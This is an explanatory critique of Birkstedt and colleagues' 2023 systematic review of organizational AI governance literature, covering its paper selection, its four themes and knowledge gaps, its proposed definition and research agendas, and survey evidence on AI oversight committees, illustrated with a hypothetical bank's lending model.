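# The 2023 literature review "AI governance: themes, knowledge gaps and future agendas" by Birkstedt, Minkkinen, Tandon and Mäntymäki

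## What did the review set out to learn, and how was it done?

Organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide who may build or buy a system, what data may go into it, who checks its results and who answers for its mistakes. Organizational AI governance is the set of rules, practices, processes and tools they use to do this, as distinct from the laws and treaties states use to try to steer the technology. *AI governance* (2023), by Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues, is a systematic review of the academic literature on the subject. The four authors, all at the Turku School of Economics in Finland, collected 68 papers, sorted their contents into themes and listed what they left unknown. They classed 61 of the papers as conceptual, meaning papers that argue, define or propose something without collecting their own data, and only three as empirical. Their call for more empirical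 research relies heavily on that imbalance, so it matters how they chose the papers.

### The problem and the people

By 2019 governments, professional associations, companies and others had published more than 80 ethics guidelines and policy documents for AI, by a count that Birkstedt and colleagues take from a paper by Mittelstadt. The documents repeat the same values, such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, but leave open how to apply them. A bank that commits to fairness, for example, still has to choose what to measure (equal approval rates across groups, or equal error rates?), on which data and how often, and it has to give somebody the authority to withdraw a lending model that fails. Researchers call the distance between the published values and daily work the principles-to-practice gap, and Birkstedt and colleagues treat governance inside the organization as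 the way to close it.

Three of the review's four authors had already worked on the problem in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022), which proposed an "hourglass model" of organizational AI governance. The gap remained after the review, at least in the literature. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) examined nine reviews from 2020 to 2024 and found that few describe governance mechanisms that an organization could act on.

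In a systematic literature review, unlike an ordinary survey of a field, the reviewers fix a protocol beforehand. They decide where to search, which search terms to use, which papers to keep and how to judge them, and they report all this so that others can repeat the review. The Turku authors followed PRISMA, a widely used set of reporting guidelines for such reviews. A protocol makes it harder for reviewers to pick the papers they favour, but it protects much less against searching in the wrong place.

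The authors justified a new review by the absence of one about organizations. Sigfrids, Nieminen and colleagues (2022), in *How Should Public Administrations Foster the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence?*, had looked at public administrations, which left out private companies. An earlier review by Sharma, Yadav and Chopra dealt with AI as an instrument of government, a different subject. Birkstedt and colleagues therefore asked three questions:

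1. How does the literature conceive of AI governance at the level of the organization?
2. What are the main themes in the research, and what are the gaps in knowledge?
3. What agendas for future work follow from the literature?

Teemu Birkstedt, the first author, came to research from industry. According to the University of Turku's *Teemu Birkstedt* profile, Birkstedt worked on strategic data services at Nokia, co-founded the AI company Bigdatapump and is now Professor of Practice in information systems science. The review became the first of four articles in Birkstedt's doctoral dissertation, *Governing artificial intelligence* (2024). Matti Mäntymäki, the last and corresponding author, presided over its defence as custos in November 2024, according to the University of Turku's *Dissertation defence (Information Systems)* (2024) notice. Matti Minkkinen had written on AI auditing and on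 networks of organizations around responsible AI. Anushree Tandon had experience with the method, and the protocol draws on two of Tandon's earlier systematic reviews, one about blockchain in healthcare and the other about jealousy on social media.

The review was part of the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) project. Business Finland, the Finnish state's agency for funding innovation, funded the project through its AI Business programme.

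### From 1,071 records to 68 papers

To choose search terms, Birkstedt and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "artificial intelligence" and "governance" and read the first 300 results, stopping there because later pages added little. This gave them "AI", "black box", "neural networks", "machine learning" and "deep learning". They then showed the list to two experts, a senior academic and an AI specialist from industry, and on their advice added "ML" and "ethics". The experts suggested "ethics" because writing on AI governance draws so much on AI ethics.

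Birkstedt and colleagues wanted to draw their categories from the papers themselves, so they deliberately did not start from the vocabulary of IT governance, the older discipline of controlling an organization's information technology, which has established frameworks such as COBIT. They worried that using it would force a new field into old categories.

Birkstedt and colleagues searched three databases: Scopus and Web of Science, which index journals across many disciplines, and the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which covers computer science. They left out medical databases because they thought AI governance in medicine raises questions specific to that sector. They searched in two rounds, in March 2021 and January 2022, for articles published from 2010 to 2021. The searches returned 1,071 articles.

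Two authors screened these independently and kept 82, with a third deciding where they disagreed. The reviewers then used citation chaining, which means following a paper's references backward and the papers that cite it forward. This turned up 50 more articles, 15 of which met the selection criteria, bringing the total to 97. The reviewers then scored these for quality and kept 68.

The score had five parts, four of which were yes-or-no criteria worth two points each. The fifth part added a paper's citation count to an h-index (a journal or author has an h-index of 20 when 20 of its papers have at least 20 citations each). A sum above 100 earned two points, 75 to 99 one and a half, 49 to 74 one, and anything lower none. A paper needed five points out of ten.

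| Yes/no criteria met | Points from these | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8 | In, whatever the citations |
| 3 | 6 | In, whatever the citations |
| 2 | 4 | In only if citations plus h-index reach 49 |
| 1 | 2 | Out (the maximum is 4) |
| 0 | 0 | Out (the maximum is 2) |

The citation measure therefore determines whether a paper is included only when the paper meets exactly two of the four criteria. Even then, it matters only whether the sum reaches 49, because one point has the same effect as two, so the finer bands don't change which papers are included. The authors do not comment on this, but it follows from their rule.

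For each stage they report how well the two readers agreed, using a statistic called kappa. It corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement on a scale where zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. It was 0.65 for the selection of articles and 0.71 for the quality scoring, and the authors call both values good.

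The kappa of 0.65 is a little less reassuring than it looks, because the two readers rejected almost everything. If each accepted about 8% of the 1,071 records, which is the share that survived, they would agree about 86% of the time by chance, mostly on rejections. A kappa of 0.65 would then mean that they agreed on about 95% of the records and disagreed on roughly fifty. This is a rough estimate, not a figure from the review, and the readers' real rates may have differed. But fifty disputed records is a lot compared with 82 accepted ones, so a fair part of the final list must have been settled by discussion. Kappa also measures only consistency, so two readers who make the same mistakes will still score well.

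Two authors coded the 68 papers in two rounds. In the first, open coding, each worked alone, taking notes on a paper's main ideas and giving the notes short labels, such as "ethical principles" or "policy to practice". The two then compared labels and agreed on a common set. In the second, axial coding, they grouped the labels into broader categories, again first alone and then together. Agreement between them in this round, measured by kappa, was 0.86. They then formed four themes from the categories: technology, stakeholders and context, regulation, and processes.

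### Who wrote the 68 papers

The search went back to 2010, but the oldest paper in the sample is from 2017. The sample includes one paper from that year, 11 each from 2018 and 2019, 23 from 2020 and 22 from 2021. Of these, 52 appeared in journals and 16 in conference proceedings. The largest source is the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, with six papers.

Half of the 68 papers had lead authors in the United Kingdom (21) or the United States (13). The lead author had a university affiliation in 57 papers. Company affiliations appear six times and public-sector affiliations three times, and some authors reported more than one affiliation. The people who run AI systems are thinly represented, which is perhaps unsurprising in academic journals.

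By method, Birkstedt and colleagues count 61 conceptual papers, four literature reviews and three empirical studies.

### Does the count of three hold up?

The authors suggest that empirical work is scarce partly because AI ethics scholarship is largely conceptual. That is plausible, but their search would also have tilted the sample toward conceptual work, because it included the term "ethics" and left out IT governance. The size of this effect depends on whether the query required the word "ethics". If it did, the search would have missed studies of how companies control their AI that never use the word. If "ethics" was only an alternative term, the search would have brought in extra papers from a mostly conceptual field.

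They concede part of this in their section on limitations, where they say that more databases and additional keywords, for instance from IT governance, could have produced a more comprehensive sample. They also say they were surprised to find IT governance perspectives largely absent, perhaps because the field is young and their own paper focused explicitly on ethics. Their surprise is a little odd, since they had decided not to search for those perspectives. They explain that terminology in the field varies so much that a broader search would have returned a larger and more mixed pool of studies. That is a fair reason for a narrow search, but it is also a reason not to treat the count of three as complete for the whole field.

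The review's sample of 68 studies omits some known empirical research on AI governance inside organizations. Seppälä, Birkstedt and Mäntymäki (2021), in *From Ethical AI Principles to Governed AI*, interviewed experts in organizations that deploy AI. Papagiannidis, Enholm and colleagues (2021), in *Deploying AI Governance Practices*, did a case study of AI governance in practice. Neither study is in the sample, though both fall within the search period. A 2021 conference paper by Mayer and colleagues on how corporations encourage AI ethics is also missing, even though Birkstedt and colleagues cite both it and the interview study as examples of empirical research when they discuss knowledge gaps.

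The reviewers must have known about both omitted studies. Two of them wrote the interview study, and the case study appeared in a conference volume that Mäntymäki co-edited, immediately before a chapter by Minkkinen, Zimmer and Mäntymäki. The omissions are partly to the reviewers' credit, since reviewers who follow a protocol cannot add their own papers by hand. But the protocol missed or excluded the kind of study whose scarcity became one of the review's main results.

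The authors do not explain the absences, and the likely causes differ from paper to paper. The abstract of the case study does not mention ethics, so a query that required the word could have missed it. That cannot explain the absence of the interview study, which has "ethical" in its title, but timing might. The study was presented at the International Conference on Information Systems, which meets in December, and the last search took place the following January, perhaps before the databases had added it. The 16 conference papers in the sample include none from that conference or from its European counterpart, where Mayer and colleagues presented. This gap is surprising because the researchers work in a department of information systems.

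The citation measure puts new work at a disadvantage, because a paper a few months old has had no time to collect citations, but the effect looks limited. An h-index belongs to a journal or an author, so a new article from an established journal or author could reach 49 without any citations of its own, and a paper that met three of the four criteria did not need them. The 22 papers from 2021 show that recent work could get through. The scoring also removed only 29 papers, whereas the screening before it removed 989, so if empirical studies were lost after the search, it was more likely during the screening.

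The review probably also missed relevant studies by leaving out medical databases, since hospitals are an obvious place to study AI governance in practice. The sample still includes two papers from the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, one from the *Asian Bioethics Review*, and one on ethics boards for health research.

Birkstedt and colleagues do not say which three papers they counted as empirical, and the titles suggest more than three candidates. One paper reports US public opinion on AI governance, another concerns how AI practitioners attribute ethical responsibility, a third is an exploratory study of how companies bridge principles and practice, and a fourth maps the debate about algorithms in the mainstream media. If analyzing documents counts as collecting data, the media paper probably belongs with the others, which brings the total to at least four. This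 is an inference from titles, and Birkstedt and colleagues may have had good reasons to count differently.

None of this comes close to overturning the general picture that few of the studies were empirical. Adding the three missing studies would bring the empirical papers to six out of 71, or about 8%. The search would have had to miss about 19 empirical studies, and no conceptual ones, for empirical work to make up even a quarter of the sample. Seppälä and colleagues also described research on AI ethics as "mostly conceptual" in 2021, but their paper shares two authors with the review, so it is hardly independent confirmation. The count of three is best read as showing that empirical studies were very few in a search that leaned toward ethics.

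A more serious doubt is whether the 68 papers are all about organizational AI governance, as the review describes them. None of the listed search terms restricts the results to organizations, and the sample includes a proposal for an international AI regulator, a paper on the global governance of military AI and the survey of American public opinion. The review also notes that the definitions it found tended to concern public policy and applied ethics. Its finding that the literature pays little attention to processes inside organizations may therefore be partly due to the many papers that were never about organizations. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024), a systematic review of 61 studies based on a different search, found more governance solutions at the organizational level than at any other. The two results are compatible, since a proposed framework for organizations is not evidence that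 any organization uses it, but they show how much the findings depend on what reviewers search for.

Birkstedt and colleagues acknowledge two further limitations of their sample. Only some of the papers define AI governance explicitly, and the definitions differ, which made them hard to combine. For its own working definition, the team had to use a paper from outside the sample, which three of its members had co-written after the search period. They also accept that the small number of empirical findings in the literature limits how far their conclusions generalize. They expected the number of empirical studies to grow within a few years and called for new reviews once it had.

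## What did the review find in the literature, and what did it find missing?

The few reviewed papers that define AI governance disagree about what it covers. Birkstedt and colleagues reproduce definitions from five. Only one of these papers comes close to the review's own subject. It is a 2020 paper on Oman about how government agencies can get value from AI while managing risk and resources, and it uses much of the vocabulary of IT governance, a discipline the reviewers had chosen not to start from.

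The broadest definition is from Butcher and Beridze, who in 2019 described AI governance as "a variety of tools, solutions, and levers that influence AI development and applications". This would cover almost any attempt by anyone to influence AI. Their examples include technology companies turning down certain projects, technical methods for explaining a model's output, legislation and new regulators.

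In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) define AI governance quite differently, as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". They took this definition from a research agenda of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Their essay is about how governments make policy to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so it offers little to a company looking for a way to control its own software.

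The review quotes this definition correctly in a table, but its main text paraphrases it as being about how humans can best advance AI development. That changes the meaning, because navigating a dangerous transition might require holding the technology back. One proposal Perry and Uuk survey is a complete moratorium on research into artificial general intelligence. Their strand of work has its own literature, which Maas (2023) reviewed in *Advanced AI governance*, covering the problems of advanced AI, the actors who could address them, and concrete policy proposals.

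The answer to the first research question is mostly negative because the sampled papers don't share a concept of AI governance inside an organization. Birkstedt and colleagues partly attribute this to the lack of agreement on what AI is.

### Four themes, each with a gap

The reviewers named a gap in knowledge for each of their four themes. They also list which papers they placed where, so it is possible to count them:

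| Theme | Papers | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | 22 | How to build governance into the design and operation of AI systems |
| Stakeholders and context | 27 | How roles, culture and politics affect governance |
| Regulation | 18 | Whether ethical principles and rules work |
| Processes | 23 | How organizations carry out oversight, audits and assessments |

The counts add up to 90 because 18 papers appear under more than one theme.

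A hypothetical example, not taken from the review, helps show how the themes differ. Suppose a bank uses machine learning to decide on personal loan applications. A model uses records of past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to default, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above a cut-off.

### Technology: can anyone understand the system?

The technology papers deal with data, algorithms and whole systems. At the bank, the data are the old loan records and the algorithm is the procedure that turns an applicant's details into a risk estimate. The system also includes the cut-off, the software that fetches credit records and the loan officer who can overrule the result. Domanski, one of the reviewed authors, argues that bias can come from the design, the code or the data, and that each source needs its own remedy. For instance, correcting the code will not help much if the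 bank's records reflect years of prejudiced lending.

Larsson and Heintz, also in the sample, make a similar distinction between algorithmic transparency, which concerns one component, and AI transparency, which concerns the overall system. Even if the bank published its exact formula for estimating risk, a refused applicant might still not know the reason, because the bank might have lowered the cut-off that week or an officer might have intervened.

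Much of the literature treats opacity as a technical problem. Learning algorithms form rules that no developer wrote, so people can't follow how they reach their results. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues against this view. People build or adopt a system for some purpose, and in doing so they judge it fit for that purpose. Others can then examine the judgement, in two ways:

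- **Intensional understanding** comes from the design: what the system is for, which alternatives its makers rejected and why, and how they tested it.
- **Extensional understanding** comes from measuring what goes into the system, what comes out and what happens as a result.

Kroll concludes that if outsiders still cannot understand the system, it is because the people who control it have not done this work or will not share it. On this view, opacity results from the choices of those who have power over the system.

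In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay their loans. A competent review should reject the model, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and applicants could dress up just to get approved. Reviewers could see this without tracing the model's calculations. Kroll also doubts the value of explaining each decision separately, because people tend to trust machines and an explanation can sound plausible even when the decision is wrong. An explanation given to one applicant also wouldn't show whether the bank refuses a whole group too often.

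Later writers still defend the idea that some opacity is technical. *Freedom under algorithms*, an article about workers managed by algorithms, treats unpredictability as inherent in such systems. *Stop comparing spells*, on quantitative medicine, points out that a deep neural network spreads its computation over millions of parameters, with no clean intermediate steps to point to. But these objections do not refute the argument, because Kroll concedes that learned models are generally hard to understand mechanically. As *Transparency as design publicity* observes, much of the dispute depends on what "explaining the model" means.

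The remaining disagreement is over whether it's enough to show that a model works. *Stop comparing spells* presents the move from explaining methods to demonstrating that they work as a decline in standards, whereas Kroll thinks careful validation does more good than describing the mechanism. Validation by outcomes is hard in lending, because a bank can check whether the people it lent to repaid, but it usually can't learn whether the people it refused would have.

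Birkstedt and colleagues summarize this argument fairly when they describe the technology theme. But when they describe the gap, they cite Kroll for the view that inscrutability is a technical challenge stemming from the attributes of algorithms, and infer a need for technical tools that explain AI. Kroll's paper argues against a position close to this one. If the bank followed the review on this point, it might buy an explanation tool when it should document and disclose how it designed and tested the model.

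The gap does not depend on this misreading. Algorithms usually run as parts of larger information systems, and the reviewers found little about how to build governance into those systems. They also found very little overlap between the engineering literature and the literature on ethics and regulation. The bank's developers would want to know, for example, whether a failed fairness test should automatically stop a new version of the model from going live. The reviewed papers discuss fairness at length but give little evidence on such practical questions.

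### Stakeholders and context: who is responsible?

The review lists managers, developers, users and the people who set a system's specifications as internal stakeholders. Its longer external list includes all four groups again, along with technology companies, regulators, standards bodies, insurers, auditors, the media and the people whom a system affects. Birkstedt and colleagues remark only that the roles may overlap, but listing a group twice can make sense, for example if a bank buys its model from a vendor and the developers therefore work outside the bank and answer to somebody else.

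The reviewers report that technical expertise and power are concentrated in a few organizations, particularly large technology companies with extensive datasets. They draw on *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020) to discuss relations between the people who order a system and those who build it. The paper is one of the few in the sample with original data. Orr and Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies, and asked how they made decisions and what part ethics played.

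The practitioners attributed responsibility to many parties. They said lawmakers, employers and clients set the limits, and one described a boss or client as always "telling you what to do, not how to do it". They accepted some responsibility for the technical choices they made within those limits. Once a product was in use, they assigned part of the responsibility to its users and even to the machine, since both could behave in ways the makers had not foreseen. Orr and Davis call this pattern ethical dispersion.

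They explain it by two imbalances. Lawmakers, organizations and clients have more power than the practitioners, while the practitioners have technical knowledge that the people giving the orders lack. The review mentions the imbalance of power from this study but leaves out the imbalance of knowledge, which is at least as important for governance. The bank's managers may have full authority over the lending model and still be unable to tell whether the data scientists have made a bad trade-off, and more authority wouldn't help them tell. The study is based on only 21 interviews in one country, so it can show how some practitioners talk about responsibility, but not how common the pattern is or who made which decision in practice.

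The same theme covers culture and politics. Some reviewed authors argue that AI systems reflect the cultural assumptions of large American companies, and others compare how the United States, China and Europe balance markets, individual rights and the state. A few examine safety culture within organizations or toxic workplaces that obstruct governance. Others propose cooperation, including through an international AI organization.

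Birkstedt and colleagues nevertheless name the lack of attention to context as the second gap. This seems to conflict with their own list, in which stakeholders and context is the largest of the four themes and 15 of its 27 papers come under "sociopolitical context". Auditing has only one paper. The claim makes more sense if it is about the context of a particular organization. Many of the 15 papers deal with nations, public opinion or international cooperation, so they would not help much in finding out whether the bank's data scientists dare to object to a model, or whether bonuses for loan volume make managers unwilling to hear objections.

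### Regulation: do principles and rules work?

The regulation theme covers both hard regulation (binding law) and soft regulation, such as standards, certificates and ethical guidelines. The bank in the illustration must obey laws on discrimination and data protection, but it can choose whether to adopt a technical standard or publish AI principles. The reviewers say standards for AI governance are at an early stage. Their examples include a working group on trustworthy AI at the International Organization for Standardization and P7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineers' association IEEE.

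More of the discussion is about ethical principles. The published guidelines tend to converge on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and acting justly. Some authors add a fifth, that people should be able to understand AI and hold someone accountable for it. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that principles which work reasonably well in medicine may not work in AI development, because the two fields differ in four ways.

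1. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty, which means a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. Developers in companies have no comparable duty to the people whom their systems affect. The bank's data scientists work for the bank, whose interests may conflict with the applicant's.
2. Medicine has had centuries to develop norms of good conduct, often by revising them after terrible failures. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such common history.
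3. Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing. In AI, most methods for building values into design have been tried mainly in universities.
4. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and patients can sue. AI developers rarely face penalties of that kind.

Mittelstadt argues that the agreement on principles also hides disagreement about what they mean. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the bank for loans, and 80 in group A but only 60 in group B would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people, so the approval rates would be 80% and 60%. If the bank decided that fairness meant equal approval rates, say 70% in each group, it would have to refuse ten people in group A who would have repaid and lend to ten in group B who would default. Both policies could be called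 fair, and the bank can't choose between them using a principle of fairness alone.

Hospitals have budgets too, and private companies develop many treatments, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from putting profit ahead of patients' health. He accepts that the principled approach could succeed in AI if it led to similar rules there. His objection to borrowing from medicine therefore depends on what the law requires of developers, which can change.

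The review gives the first three of these differences but omits the fourth, the lack of legal and professional accountability. Elsewhere it cites another author for the related point that ethical principles, unlike laws, have no enforcement mechanism. The review also omits the evidence Mittelstadt reports on codes of ethics in general, which would be more useful to add than the fourth difference. One study found that the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organization made the code part of its culture and enforced it.

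This evidence narrows the third gap, the uncertain effectiveness of principles and regulation. Birkstedt and colleagues are right that there were few studies of AI principles in particular, but the bank could still reasonably expect a published principle to do little unless somebody enforced it.

The claim about regulation has weaker support. The reviewers excluded hard law from their search, but found papers discussing it anyway and included it in the theme. Only three papers are coded for hard regulation. The reviewers acknowledge that legislation deserves its own review, but they still list the effectiveness of regulation among the gaps. This is a serious restriction for lending. Kroll mentions two American credit laws whose notices of adverse decisions help people get errors corrected. A search that excluded law was unlikely to find research on how well such rules work.

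### Processes: what do organizations do?

The papers on processes describe three main mechanisms. One is human oversight, and much of the discussion is about where people should enter the "loop". In the review, "human-in-the-loop" means using human judgement to improve a system, such as by having workers label training data. Other authors extend the idea to whole communities or societies, whose members would help settle the values a system should follow. At the bank, a loan officer could provide oversight simply by checking refusals before they go out.

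Another mechanism is ethics-based auditing, in which auditors examine whether a system meets ethical requirements. Risk and impact assessments are used to estimate whom a system will affect and how, sometimes before anyone has permission to build it. The Canadian government uses an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and a data protection impact assessment under European law serves a similar purpose for personal data. The bank might use an assessment before launch to predict who would lose access to credit, then check that prediction with an audit a year later.

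The fourth gap is that few researchers have studied how organizations carry out these mechanisms. Birkstedt and colleagues find that it is often unclear who should take part, and they cite a warning by Metcalf and colleagues that impact assessments can become abstract exercises with little connection to real harms. To judge the bank's oversight, one would need to know not only that a human is in the loop but also how long the officer spends on each case, how often officers overrule the model, and whether they are penalized for it when a loan goes bad.

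This gap is close to the one about technology: "limited understanding of the implementation of AI governance" and "insufficient operationalization" of its processes could easily describe the same problem. In the review's discussion, the technology gap is mainly about building governance into systems, and the process gap is mainly about the procedures and roles in the organization around them. At the bank, a software rule that blocks an untested model falls under the technology gap, and a committee that decides what to do about the blocked model falls under the process gap.

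### How separate are the themes and the gaps?

The boundaries between the review's four themes are less clear than its sorting of the papers suggests. Of the 68 papers, 50 appear under only one theme. Two appear under all four, and both propose broad frameworks for governing AI. But standards are coded under processes and discussed under regulation, and audits count as both soft regulation and a process. The coders' high agreement does not rule out this overlap, since people can apply overlapping categories consistently.

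Birkstedt and colleagues also place ethical principles inconsistently. The principles belong to the regulation theme, but when the reviewers compare their themes with the working definition they adopted, they match "principles of ethical AI" to stakeholders and context. They call the similarity between the definition and the themes striking. It is less so given that principles had to change theme to make the match and that the definition was largely the reviewers' own.

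Some overlap between the themes is probably unavoidable. Processes are ways of governing, while the other themes mostly concern what an organization governs, for whom and under which rules. When the bank audits its lending model against a standard to protect applicants, the audit involves all four themes. The themes work better as a checklist than as separate parts of the field.

The gaps also overlap because there are too few empirical studies. According to the review, this shortage gives all four a similar form, in which researchers know what the issues are but not enough about them. The shortage is therefore a large part of why each gap exists, rather than a fifth gap. A good case study of one bank could reduce all four a little by following a model from its design through to the complaints of refused applicants.

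More data would not completely fill the gaps, though. A case study could show which definition of fairness the bank used, who chose it and how it affected approval rates, but not whether that definition was the right one.

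## What did the authors propose, and has it been taken up?

Birkstedt and colleagues found no shared concept of organizational AI governance in the 68 papers, so they proposed one. They also proposed four research agendas, an internal body they call an AI oversight unit, and a wider approach called collaborative governance. Many organizations now have some kind of body that oversees AI, but it often lacks the power to stop a project. None of the evidence links these bodies to the review.

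### A definition in two versions

The working definition comes from *Defining organizational AI governance* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022), a short paper by three of the review's authors and Mika Viljanen of Turku's law faculty. They built on the work of Schneider and colleagues, who defined AI governance in a business as the rules, practices and processes that keep its AI in line with its strategies and objectives. Mäntymäki and colleagues thought this largely left out law and ethics, so they added both. They also added technological tools for governing AI, such as software that detects bias, because none of the earlier definitions they examined covered them.

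The main text of the review quotes the result word for word, but the abstract gives a different version:

| Element | Abstract | Main text | Theme the authors match it to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules, practices and processes | Yes | Yes | Processes |
| Technological tools | No | Yes | Technology |
| The organization's strategies, objectives and values | Yes | Yes | None |
| Legal requirements | Yes | Yes | Regulation |
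| Ethical principles | Yes | Yes, those the organization follows | Stakeholders and context |
| Requirements set by stakeholders | Yes | No | None |

The abstract therefore drops the element that the 2022 paper had presented as missing from earlier work. Adding stakeholders has larger consequences. The main text's version requires an organization to obey the law, but otherwise to follow only its own strategy and the principles it has chosen. A bank could meet that standard by adopting one vague sentence about fairness, without consulting anyone outside. The abstract's version would also require the bank to consider what loan applicants require of it. The authors don't explain the change, which may just be loose summarizing.

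The two versions of the definition also weaken the match the authors see between it and their four themes. The main text's version doesn't mention stakeholders, which may be why ethical principles had to take their place. The abstract's version includes stakeholders but has nothing that matches the technology theme. Even where the words agree, the match is loose, because the tools in the definition are means of governing, while the technology theme is mostly about the systems that need governing.

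The definition and the themes were not independent either. The definition paper came out after the review's last search, but the journal had received it in December 2021, a month before that search. So three of the review's four authors had already written the definition when they finished collecting papers. Some resemblance is therefore to be expected, and it is weak evidence that the literature supports the definition.

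The Turku definition also leaves out who decides and who answers for it, which are central to IT governance. Mäntymäki and colleagues quote Weill and Ross, who define IT governance as specifying "the decision rights and accountability framework" for the use of IT. Any of the rules, practices, processes and tools in the Turku definition could settle who decides, but the definition doesn't require them to. The proposal for an oversight unit has the same weakness.

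### Four agendas

The authors turn each theme and its gap into an agenda, which contains both work for organizations and studies for researchers.

Under the **technical agenda**, organizations would build governance into the routines they use to develop, run and update software (DevOps, or MLOps for machine learning). They would also manage all their AI systems together. For example, a bank's lending, fraud and marketing models might share the same customer data, so a fault in the data would affect all three. The authors want researchers to evaluate whether guidelines such as the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* are usable for designing systems, and to find out which governance tasks software could automate.

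In the **stakeholder and contextual agenda**, the authors ask for studies of how data scientists, developers and managers divide the work, and of what vendors and consultancies contribute. They also want more attention to investors, the media and suppliers, whom earlier research had largely ignored, and to what happens to governance when a few parties hold most of the power.

The **regulatory agenda** concerns keeping an organization's processes in line with law and ethical guidelines, which will probably require staff training. Researchers would study how policies and laws become practical mechanisms, and how to resolve disagreements about whether those mechanisms work. The authors also suggest drawing ethical principles from internet governance and corporate social responsibility as well as from medicine.

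The **process agenda** has the most detailed research plan. The authors want to know how organizations carry out oversight, audits and impact assessments, how individual employees do this work, and what helps or hinders them. They propose interviews, surveys and case studies, including case studies of ethics-based audits. They also suggest surveying outside groups about an organization's efforts and repeating studies at regular intervals so the organization can track the effects over time.

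They call the process agenda the "glue" between the other three, which they see as largely about aims. A bank may want a model it can explain, fair treatment of applicants and compliance with the law, but it will get none of these unless somebody tests the model, hears complaints and checks the legal requirements. The division is rough, since the other three agendas also include building governance into software development, which is a means.

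These plans suit the gaps about implementation better than the gap about effectiveness. A case study can show how a bank audits its lending model, but it can't easily show whether applicants fare better as a result. Researchers need a comparison to show that, for example between branches that introduce a new check early and branches that introduce it later. The authors call for research on effectiveness but don't propose such a comparison.

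They chose not to propose a full operating framework like COBIT. They thought the literature was still too varied to condense into one, and that matters such as ethics guidelines and broad impact assessments set AI governance apart from traditional IT governance. This choice seems right for a literature with so little data, though it gives managers headings without instructions for what to do under them.

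The authors expect organizations to borrow from COBIT, and they describe AI governance as a complement to IT governance. In the 2022 paper, three of them had treated AI governance as part of IT governance and thought it might eventually be absorbed completely. This makes their decision to leave IT governance terms out of their literature search harder to defend.

### The AI oversight unit

The most concrete proposal is that organizations using AI consider setting up an AI oversight unit. The unit would enable and oversee governance processes, make sure operational standards are met, and give advice. It could also start staff training and deal with outside stakeholders. People could bring it hard questions, such as when and how closely a human should check a system. At the bank, a data scientist might ask the unit whether loan officers should review every refusal or only a sample.

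Birkstedt and colleagues compare the oversight unit to the data protection officer, an internal role that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires in many organizations. Under the GDPR, an employer may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it, and the officer reports directly to top management. The comparison is useful, but Birkstedt and colleagues don't say whether the unit should have similar protection, whom it should report to or whether it could stop an AI system.

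They concede that review boards, one of their models for the unit, can lack transparency and fail to represent the people affected. They also accept that a unit cannot replace commitment from senior management, and warn against "checkbox ethics".

Another difficulty, which they don't discuss, is that a unit that helps design an audit procedure may later have to judge whether it works. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models divides such roles. Developers have to allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough resources, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A bank faces different risks, but it could separate these roles in a similar way by having its internal auditors check the oversight unit.

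### Do organizations have such a unit?

The largest available survey comes from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which questioned more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. The results appear in its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), produced with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Of the respondents, 39% said their organization had an AI governance committee. The share was about half where the organization already used AI for tasks such as data analysis, and 9% where it did not use AI.

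The IAPP also counted committees that discuss AI among other topics, so a risk committee that discussed AI twice a year might qualify. People who answer a privacy association's survey probably work in organizations that take governance more seriously than most.

One company in the report, Mastercard, has something close to the proposed unit. A team that includes lawyers, compliance officers and data scientists screens AI projects, and a council of senior leaders reviews any that could be high-risk. Mastercard created this central programme by combining privacy and data teams that had worked together on GDPR compliance. It did so in 2022, a year before the review appeared, so the idea did not come from the review.

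*Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026) surveyed senior staff at 351 organizations, 73% of which used AI. In Europe, 27% of the organizations had an AI governance committee, though such a committee may not have much power. In the Asia-Pacific region, 39% had one, but that is only about 19 of 49 organizations.

Respondents also reported how much authority their organization's highest AI governance role had. Of the 285 organizations that answered, 58 (about 20%) said it could approve or veto AI systems. Another 113 described an influential advisory role, and 95 said the role was symbolic or limited to documentation and compliance. Respondents most often chose "not sure" when asked whom the role reported to.

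These figures probably overstate how common such roles are, because the researchers found organizations partly by searching for phrases such as "AI governance committee" and looking through job advertisements. Both methods favour organizations that have the roles or are hiring for them.

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies. Only one official named an AI-specific body with formal authority. The researchers recruited all six through a single training course, so the interviews can't show how common such bodies are. They suggest why such bodies might be rare, however, since well-established governance generally existed only where the law required it.

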